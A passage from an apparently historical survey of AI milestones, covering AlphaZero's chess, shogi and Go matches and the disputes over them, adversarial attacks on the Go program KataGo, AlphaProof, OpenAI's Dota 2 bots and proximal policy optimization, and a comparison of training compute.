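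Moving a pawn from e2 to e4, for example, corresponds to the entry for square e2 in the plane for "two squares forward". The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. In a position with 35 legal moves, this discards more than 99% of the outputs. DeepMind also tried a plain list of moves, which trained slightly more slowly but gave almost the same final result.

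The convolutional network was a less natural fit for chess than for Go. Its filters cover 3 × 3 squares, so information travels one square per layer and needs seven layers to get from a queen to a target on the far side of the board. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* describes a network of 19 residual blocks with two convolutional layers each, which is more than deep enough.

### The matches of 2017 and 2018

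The two papers report different matches, with different conditions for the opponents. In both papers, AlphaZero's opponent in Go was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Chess against Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
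| Shogi against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% won |
| Go against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% won |
| Training time for chess, shogi and Go | 9 hours, 12 hours, 34 hours | 9 hours, 12 hours, 13 days |
| Chips for self-play | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Chips for training the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Positions per second in chess | 80,000 (Stockfish 70 million) | 60,000 (Stockfish 60 million) |
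| Positions per second in shogi | 40,000 (Elmo 35 million) | 60,000 (Elmo 25 million) |

In the matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. It searched about a thousandth as many chess positions as Stockfish, but far more than a person does. Demis Hassabis told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision.

The Elo formula turns these scores into rating differences. Counting draws as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100 in the first chess match and 574.5 out of 1,000 in the second:

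$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36}\approx 100,\qquad 400\log_{10}\frac{0.5745}{0.4255}\approx 52$$

AlphaZero's lead of 100 points in the first match was clear but not enormous, and it was only about half as large in the longer match, where conditions suited Stockfish better. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the games were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 68 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second. Most of the lead in the first match came from games in which AlphaZero played White and so moved first. It scored 75% with White, a lead of 191 points, and 53% with Black, a lead of 21.

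The lead in shogi was about 400 points in both papers, although frequent draws in chess make differences there look smaller. In Go it was 70 to 78. Silver and colleagues take the Go result as evidence that a general method can do as well as one that exploits symmetry. But in the preprint's run, AlphaZero played 21 million training games, compared with 4.9 million for the version of AlphaGo Zero it faced, and trained on batches twice as large. It also didn't play the stronger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) call the program the strongest player in history at all three games, which the Go match didn't establish.

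### Was the first match fair?

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the first result "not particularly meaningful", Peter Doggers of Chess.com reports in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad objected that the fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from spending extra time on critical moves, as it normally could. He also said that the version was a year old, ran more parallel search threads than its developers had properly tested, and had much too small a hash table, which stores positions already evaluated. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish searched about 4.2 billion in a minute, so a 1 GB table had only about a quarter of a byte for each.

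The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) describes further objections from José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. He pointed out that AlphaZero had much more powerful hardware than Stockfish, and that nobody could check the results independently because DeepMind had not released the program. DeepMind had also published only ten of the 100 games, all of them AlphaZero wins. Others pointed out that Stockfish had played without an opening book (a collection of prepared first moves) or endgame tablebases, which give perfect play when few pieces remain. Chess for All Ages (2018) lists both omissions among the complaints in a discussion on the website ChessBase.

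The preprint also reported 1,200 games against Stockfish that began from the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of about 78 Elo points, so it was unbeaten only in the separate 100-game match.

The *Science* paper addressed most of the other complaints. Stockfish had 44 threads on 44 processor cores, a 32 GB hash table, endgame tablebases and control over its own time. In separate matches, AlphaZero also beat a development version from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that the book helped Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games as White. Some of those wins may be due to randomness that DeepMind added to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeated games. DeepMind released 210 of the chess games and the algorithm's pseudocode, but not the trained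 program.

Romstad had predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws. The share of draws did rise, from 72% to 84%, but AlphaZero still won about 26 games for every one it lost. The first match had overstated AlphaZero's advantage, as critics complained, but AlphaZero was the stronger program.

Hardware is harder to equalise. Stockfish was designed for ordinary processors and couldn't use TPUs, while AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. To compensate, DeepMind gave AlphaZero less thinking time. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, and Pete reports that Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much. Against Elmo, AlphaZero won 46% of its games with a hundredth of the time.

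### The "four hours"

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, or 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, in test games at one second per move. Many news reports said that it had mastered chess in that time. Throughout the four hours, 5,000 TPUs were generating games, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or 2.3 years of work for one chip. The same work would have taken about seven months on the four TPUs that AlphaZero used in matches. These figures exclude the 64 chips that trained the network.

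The nine-hour run produced 44 million games, or about 1,360 a second. Each move took 40 milliseconds, so an 80-move game took about 3.2 seconds, and roughly 4,300 games must have been in progress at any moment. AlphaZero had played about 19 million games by the time it passed Stockfish.

The four-hour training figure also leaves out the earlier research. AlphaZero inherited its algorithm and most of its settings from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had already tuned. The figure does show that an organisation with enough chips could get from random play to the level of the best chess programs in that time, but it is poor evidence that AlphaZero used experience or computation efficiently.

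The preprint also said that AlphaZero had reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. In Go, it said, AlphaZero had taken eight hours to overtake the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. In the *Science* version of the paper, this took 30 hours but fewer than half as many training steps.

### Leela Chess Zero and the new Stockfish

Romstad thought hobbyists could not afford this kind of training, except perhaps through an open-source project that spread the work over volunteers' computers. Such a project, Leela Chess Zero, began within weeks. Its volunteers used the method DeepMind had described to generate self-play games on their own graphics cards. By December 2018 it was playing against Stockfish in major computer tournaments, and in 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the best-known one, the Top Chess Engine Championship. This was strong independent evidence that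 AlphaZero's method worked in chess, even without DeepMind's hardware or code.

Stockfish then adopted its own neural network in version 12, released in September 2020. The network was small and used NNUE, a design Yu Nasu had developed for shogi programs. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the first layer's sums instead of recomputing them. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In 2023 Stockfish's developers removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation. They have also trained its networks on positions from Leela's games.

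The new Stockfish kept alpha-beta search and has been at or near the top of computer chess ever since. Silver and colleagues had argued in both papers that AlphaZero's results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta was inherently the better search for chess. Later results support their case for learned evaluation more than the one for Monte Carlo tree search.

### MuZero and learning the rules

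AlphaZero's search relied on a perfect simulator of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the simulator. One network turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second predicts how a move would change that state and what reward would follow, and a third estimates the policy and value. The search then explores these hidden states without using the real rules.

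Training requires MuZero's hidden states only to produce accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves, not to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the three board games and set a new record on Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method had no simulator to search with. During play, the game environment still supplied the legal moves in the current position and determined when a game ended and who had won.

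### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero often sacrificed pieces for advantages that appeared only much later, and players soon began studying its games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts emerge inside the network during training, although it never saw a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked.

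They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. If *z*<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> for those along a rejected one, they looked for the sparsest vector *v* that consistently scored the preferred line at least as high:

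$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{for every step } t$$

The researchers then kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI agent improve at similar positions and if it contained information more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board.

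Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions or other top players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives these scores without naming the players:

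| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each was tested on only a few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The study is encouraging evidence that top players can learn from the network, but it does not reliably measure how much they learn or whether it improves their results.

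### Beating superhuman Go programs

AlphaZero's match results measured its strength against opponents that were trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained programs to exploit the mistakes of one opponent. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by an improved version of AlphaZero's method.

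The attacking program, or adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

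The ring attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it lost even to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

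KataGo's self-play games evidently contained too few of these rings for it to learn how to handle them, although an idealised form of self-play would in theory reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. AlphaZero's method has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker won 65% of games against a DeepMind replica of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move.

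KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the December 2023 version, and a new ring attack still won 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move. The developer added examples of that attack too, but another variant beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest the added training made attacks harder, but KataGo still couldn't reliably recognise the general pattern, which a human player can understand once it is explained.

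### How general was it?

The word "general" in the *Science* paper's title describes the learning algorithm. Each trained network could play only one game, and DeepMind had to supply the rules, the encoding of positions and moves, and a limit on the length of games. Within those limits, the claim of generality was well supported, because the same method worked with hardly any adjustment even though chess and shogi differ from Go in their pieces, symmetries and possible results.

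In their 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero could master "potentially any perfect information game", meaning one in which each player can see everything relevant. They also acknowledged that AI systems of the time often failed when a task changed even slightly. AlphaZero did not solve that problem, because it needed a newly trained network for each new set of rules.

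Formal mathematics was a harder test of how widely the method could be applied. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm to write proofs in the formal language Lean. It treats what remains to be proved as the position and each proof step as a move, and it wins by completing the proof. Mathematics has no opponent to supply problems of the right difficulty. DeepMind therefore translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean automatically and trained AlphaProof to prove them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

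At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate system, AlphaGeometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

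A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, moved from contest problems to open ones. According to Engineer News (2026), it solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Most of the encyclopedia's conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians, according to *OEIS Open* (2026), a study that uses them to test language models. Nexus's proof-writing agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, so its results depend much less directly on AlphaZero's method than AlphaProof's did.

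## OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI bot beat the Ukrainian professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 at the video game Dota 2. They played in Seattle on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. The bot had learned by reinforcement learning and self-play, without the search that AlphaGo and AlphaZero relied on. It could play only one-on-one games with a single character. Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the normal five-a-side game under some restrictions and beat the world champions in April 2019.

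### How Dota 2 works

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps leave both bases and attack any enemies they meet. Players earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

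In the one-on-one form, the first player to kill the opponent twice or destroy a tower wins, according to Inverse. The bot and its opponents all used the same hero, Shadow Fiend. Much of the contest is over creeps. Only the player who lands the killing blow on a creep, called the last hit, gets the gold, and players can kill their own creeps to deny the opponent the reward. Shadow Fiend's main attack is the raze, an explosion on the ground that does heavy damage but is hard to land.

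Dota 2 players act in real time, in a game that runs at 30 frames a second, and see only the area around friendly units, whereas chess and Go players take turns and see the whole board. In June 2018 OpenAI counted about 1,000 valid actions at an average moment of the full game, four times as many as in Go. Searching ahead would also be slow, because the game's code takes milliseconds to compute each step, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go program.

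One-on-one Dota 2 also has hidden information and real-time play, but it leaves out teamwork, the choice among more than 100 heroes and most long-term strategy. The bot observed the game ten times a second, and its first game against Dendi lasted less than ten minutes, so it made fewer than 6,000 observations. By comparison, OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a full match.

### From March to August 2017

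OpenAI began with a bot that followed hand-written rules, which took one engineer three months. A reinforcement-learning bot, built in a week or two, then beat the rule-based one. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the researcher Szymon Sidor described this work in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017).

The first learned agent, in March, practised kiting, attacking an enemy while staying out of its reach. It beat other bots, but human players confused it. The team then randomised the units' speed, health and other properties during training, so the agent had to handle a wider range of situations. It then began to beat people.

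OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the Dendi match, gives these results. The ratings use the game's own matchmaking scale, on which 15% of players are below 1,500, 58% are below 3,000 and 99.99% are below 7,500.

| Date | Opponent | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1,500 | Tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | Same tester | 1,500 | Bot wins |
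| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Bot wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Bot barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, top one-on-one player | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

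The famous match, a 2–0 win over Dendi, is the weakest evidence of the bot's skill among the last three. A bot exactly as good as its opponent would win 2–0 a quarter of the time, but 6–0 only 1.6% of the time and 10–0 only 0.1%. Dendi was also past his peak and had a lower rating than OpenAI's semi-professional tester. The games against Sumail and Arteezy, which the bot won 6–0 and 10–0, took place backstage.

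The bot was changing daily. After losing 6–0, Sumail played the version from the day before and won two games out of three.

OpenAI tracked this progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that stores an estimate of each player's skill, μ, and the uncertainty in that estimate. A surprising result moves the estimates more than an expected one, and each game reduces the uncertainty. Once the uncertainty is small, the chance that A beats B is roughly

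$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{c}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and *c* sets the scale. On the scale that Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for OpenAI Five, a gap of 8.3 points means a win rate of about 80%, so *c* is about 9.9. The bot gained three points between its matches with Arteezy and Sumail. If the 2017 scale was the same, the newer version would have beaten the older one about 62% of the time. These ratings came from games between bots, so they don't measure how well a version would do against a person.

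### Learning "from scratch"

On the night of the match, OpenAI announced that the bot had "learned the game from scratch by self-play" and did not use imitation learning or tree search. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) gave few other details. The follow-up post described the method as self-play with "small amounts of 'coaching'" and disclosed several kinds of help.

The bot received the positions, health and other properties of nearby units as numbers from the programming interface that Valve, the game's maker, provides for bots, rather than from the screen image. The designers chose which of these properties to pass on. Brockman recalled that they had at first left out the signal that an opponent was teleporting away, which a human player can see.

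OpenAI also wrote a list of a few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy) for the bot to use in training. Pajkatt won his game on 7 August by buying an early magic wand, an item that stores charges that restore health. The bot was good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. The team added that build to the list, and the bot learned to deal with it through more self-play.

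OpenAI also coached the bot in creep blocking, an opening manoeuvre in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI trained this skill separately because the manoeuvre happens before the opponent comes into view. The follow-up post mentions only reinforcement learning, but Brockman said that November that he had first trained a network to copy creep blocking from recorded human games, and that a colleague had then improved it with reinforcement learning. If the bot at The International used that network, the claim about imitation learning was wrong for the first moments of each game. The separate training was probably unnecessary, because in 2018 a bot left to train during a team member's holiday learned to creep block with no special reward.

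On the afternoon of the Arteezy match, the newest bot was taking needless damage from the first wave of creeps. The semi-professional tester tried to exploit this and lost five times in a row, because the bot had learned to look weak and then fight back when attacked. He eventually found a way to beat it. Three hours before the match, OpenAI combined two bots, using Monday's version for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. More self-play then fixed the problem, as the bot learned to counter this tactic.

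### Reward shaping

Besides the reward for winning, the bot received small rewards for things its designers expected to be useful, such as last hits or keeping its health up. This technique, called reward shaping, gives an agent feedback throughout the game instead of only at the end.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and each last hit 0.02. A bot that loses with 40 last hits scores 0.2 more than one that loses with 30, so it can learn even from a defeat. But if last hits are worth too much, the bot might do better by prolonging a game than by winning it. OpenAI estimated that its best bot could take about 97 last hits in ten minutes, which would be worth 1.94. Two copies playing each other could also both gain reward by killing creeps instead of fighting. OpenAI Five's reward prevented this by subtracting the other team's average reward from each hero's own.

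OpenAI later trained a one-on-one bot without reward shaping, using rewards based only on whether it won or lost. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached 70 on TrueSkill, the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best bot. Part of that gap may be due to hardware, because the bot had only 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, compared with 60,000 and 256 for the main system.

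### Beating the bot by playing strangely

Sumail called the bot unbeatable. At The International, OpenAI then let players try to beat it by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Valve offered 50 prizes for a win, and players claimed all of them that night, according to htxt. Three methods worked:

- **Creep pulling.** The player lured the bot's creeps away as they appeared, again and again, until dozens were chasing the player around the map. With no creeps left to protect it, the bot's tower eventually fell. A copy of the bot was unlikely to discover this in self-play, because it means giving up last hits for minutes before any benefit appears.
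- **Early speed.** Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, let the player outrun the bot at the start and get a quick first kill. Both sides in self-play bought from OpenAI's list, so the bot had probably never met this combination.
- **Early razes.** Several strong players killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five razes in quick succession. OpenAI did not explain why this worked, but the bot's copies presumably seldom opened that way.

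Self-play had taught the bot to beat opponents that played as it did, which left it vulnerable to unfamiliar styles of play. The ring attack later exposed the same weakness in the Go program KataGo. OpenAI already knew about the problem on 12 July, when its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that people could exploit the bot "by playing weirdly", but that every extra day of training made this harder.

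Some professionals also improved by ordinary practice. By November, one who had played hundreds of games against the bot was winning 20% to 30% of them, and Sidor said this player had become almost as good as the bot at its own style. Dozens of others trained against it.

### The first assessments

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and funders, wrote on Twitter that Dota was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go", as Morris (2017) reported in *Fortune*. The number of possible actions supports this claim for the full game, but the bot had played a much smaller version. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that Shadow Fiend rewards precise timing, which bots are naturally good at. Vice called the match "pared-down" and noted that it left out runes, the power-ups that appear on the map. OpenAI replied in its follow-up that it had used standard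 tournament rules and added no simplifications for the bot.

In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, published the day after the match, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan tried to work out how the bot had been built. He correctly guessed that it could play only Shadow Fiend, read the game through Valve's interface, learned from a shaped reward and used proximal policy optimization, an existing algorithm. He also suspected that the project had taken "some grunt work" rather than many breakthroughs. Sidor later estimated that machine-learning science took a few person-weeks of the project and engineering took nearly all the rest.

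Irpan also thought that precision mattered more than the number of actions per minute, which OpenAI had stressed was similar to an average human's. In June 2018 OpenAI disclosed that the bot reacted in 67 milliseconds, while a typical person takes about 250 to react to something they see. It acknowledged that such differences matter most in one-on-one play. The bot therefore won partly because it was faster, but speed alone didn't decide the games, since Sumail beat the 9 August version twice.

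Irpan wrongly predicted that existing approaches couldn't solve the full game without new ideas.

### Proximal policy optimization

OpenAI Five used the same algorithm as the one-on-one bot. OpenAI researchers had introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), three weeks before the Dendi match. Like AlphaGo's self-play training, the algorithm makes successful actions more likely. A large change based on one batch of games can ruin a good policy, so the algorithm also removes the incentive for large changes.

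For each action in the batch, the program computes the advantage *A*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the value network expected. It also computes the ratio *r* of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

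Suppose an action has a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.20 makes the ratio 2 and the unclipped term 4, but the clipped term stays at 2.4, and the objective is the smaller of the two. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 therefore doesn't increase the objective, and the gradient there is zero.

Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the clipped term is −2.4 and the unclipped term is −3. The minimum is −3, so training still pushes the probability back down.

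OpenAI and other laboratories later used this algorithm to train language models on human feedback. In 2026, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* proposed an alternative to its clipping step.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five ran one copy of a recurrent network for each hero. The copies had no channel for sending each other messages. A setting called team spirit determined how much each hero's reward depended on the team's average, and OpenAI raised it gradually during training. The system played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. In June 2018, its hardware was not much larger than its predecessor's:

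| | One-on-one bot | OpenAI Five, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 60,000 | 128,000 |
| Graphics processors | 256 (K80) | 256 (P100, a newer model) |
| Game experience per day | About 300 years | About 180 years |
| Data per observation | 3.3 kB | 36.8 kB |

OpenAI handled long games by making the agent value distant rewards more. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such games to need a new method, such as one that plans at several levels. The half-life of a reward, meaning the delay at which it counted half as much as an immediate one, was 46 seconds at first and later five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the algorithm was half a second.

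That June, the system beat amateur teams and won two of its first three games against a semi-professional one. On 5 August it won two games against former professionals and commentators, then lost a third in which the audience had picked its heroes. At The International later that month, it lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in 52 minutes and to a team of Chinese veterans in 45. *Synced*, an AI news site, reports in *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* that the bots won most team fights but made poor strategic choices. A late rule change also hurt them. It replaced each team's five invulnerable couriers (units that carry items) with one that opponents could kill, and OpenAI had only days to retrain the bots.

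Training continued, and on 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned are excluded. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it at least once. These results are better evidence of robustness than the two games against OG, because many people could look for exploits. However, they had only four days, far less practice than some professionals had against the one-on-one bot.

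The system still played a restricted game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, compared with about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the full set. The small pool also made choosing heroes easier, because OpenAI could calculate the system's chance of winning with every pairing in advance. In the first game against OG, that estimate rose from 53% to 65% after the humans' first pick. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases and the courier. The system's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, which gave it less of an advantage than before.

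By the time OpenAI Five played OG, its training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This is roughly 800 times the computation used to train the first GPT model, and it excludes the computation used to play the training games.

### How far Dota taught OpenAI to rely on scale

OpenAI's leaders have since said the Dota project convinced them of the value of computing power. In May 2026, Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the first Dota bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that the team doubled the cores every week and the bot became twice as good each time (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026). He also testified that the 2017 win convinced everyone at OpenAI that computing power was the key resource, as TechCrunch reported in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

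Emails from the period support part of this account. In February 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that massive clusters "play a less important role". By 12 June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He used Dota as an example and asked for ten times as many graphics processors within two months. OpenAI (2024) published these emails and one Musk sent on the night of the Dendi match: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was to discuss a for-profit company that could raise more money.

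So the change of mind came before the victory, and it also had other causes. In July 2017 Sutskever cited experiments at Google and Facebook that had used far more hardware than usual, and in another account OpenAI dated the realisation to early 2017 without mentioning Dota. The emails are stronger evidence than the testimony, which came nine years later in a case where OpenAI had reason to argue that a charity could not have paid for the computers it needed. The emails suggest that Dota gave OpenAI first-hand experience of gains from scale, and that the August win made the need for money urgent.

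Brockman's account of steady doubling is also too simple. In 2017 OpenAI credited the bot's improvement to new features and better algorithms as well as scale. Berner and colleagues found that early in OpenAI Five's training, using eight times the batch size, with the extra machines to supply it, let the system reach a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast. They also found that using each piece of game data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. A second system, which they trained from scratch after the design was final, took about a fifth of the computation to train and beat the original in more than 98% of games.

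The full game did change minds about how far existing methods could go. Irpan (2018) was surprised that plain proximal policy optimization could handle such long games, and went from giving hardware and software equal credit for AI's abilities to giving hardware about 60%. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis emailed him in April 2018 that Sam Altman had said the bots' rapid improvement was making some OpenAI staff worry that human-level AI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

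## What the demonstrations shared and where they differed

All seven demonstrations trained neural networks by gradient descent, but the amount of computation they needed varied by a factor of more than 300 million. The table gives this computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. In the last column, "standard" means the result met a recognised standard, "method" that others built on it, and "early" that it arrived ahead of forecasts.

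| System | Training signal | Data | Compute | Judged by | Built in by hand | Milestone as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | The images themselves | Digits, one man's face | Under 0.0000055 | Likelihood and its bound | Shape of the latent distribution | Method |
| GAN | A second network | Digits, faces, small photos | Under 0.006 | Parzen estimates, looking at samples | Balance between the two networks | Method |
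| WaveNet | The next sound sample | 24.6 hours of English, 34.8 of Mandarin | Not reported | Listeners' ratings | Text features | Standard, method |
| Transformer | Human translations | 4.5 and 36 million sentence pairs | 0.089 | BLEU | Position encoding | Standard, method |
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | Human moves, then self-play; Zero used self-play only | 30 million human positions; 29 million games for Zero | About 1,700 for Zero | Matches | Rules, board symmetries | Standard, method, early (disputed) |
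| AlphaZero | Self-play | 21 to 44 million games per board game | No total; 5,000 TPUs for 9 to 34 hours | Matches against programs | Rules, encoding of moves | Standard, method |
| Dota 2 bot | Self-play with extra rewards | About 300 years of play a day | No total; 60,000 processor cores, 256 graphics processors | Matches against professionals | Item lists, rewards, creep-block training | Standard, in a restricted game |

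The compute figures come from *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The VAE's upper limit corresponds to just over three hours on the ordinary processor that Kingma and Welling used.

### Learning in place of hand-made rules

In each case, learned weights replaced something engineers had previously designed, such as the rules for joining speech fragments or the features in a chess program's evaluation function. People still chose the network and its objective, and several of the systems were not trained entirely end to end. AlphaGo and WaveNet both relied on several separately trained models. AlphaGo Zero and Tacotron 2 later replaced most of these, each with a single network.

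Most of the systems also needed no human labels. The exceptions were the first AlphaGo and the original Transformer.

Another advantage of self-play, OpenAI said after the Dendi match, is that "the available data improves automatically as the agent gets better". At the time, the company had downloaded 5.8 million expert Dota games and was considering having its five-a-side bot start by imitating them, but OpenAI Five used none of them. A speech model can't get more data through self-play, because someone has to record the speech.

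There is good evidence that results improved with compute for the Transformer, the game programs and, by 2018, GANs. The original VAE and WaveNet papers didn't test this. Scale can also hide mistakes. After OpenAI Five had beaten amateur teams, its developers found bugs in the training code, including one that gave the bots a large penalty for reaching level 25. OpenAI concluded that "it's possible to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs".

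### Scores, listeners and audiences

Each game produced an exact result without extra work, and the game itself was a perfect simulator for programs to practise in. Laboratories could therefore generate training data by running more games, which helps explain why the game programs used so much computing power.

Researchers moved from Parzen estimates to the Inception Score and then to FID, so there is no single agreed scale for comparing image quality from 2014 to 2018. Rows of generated faces became popular partly because people could judge them by eye.

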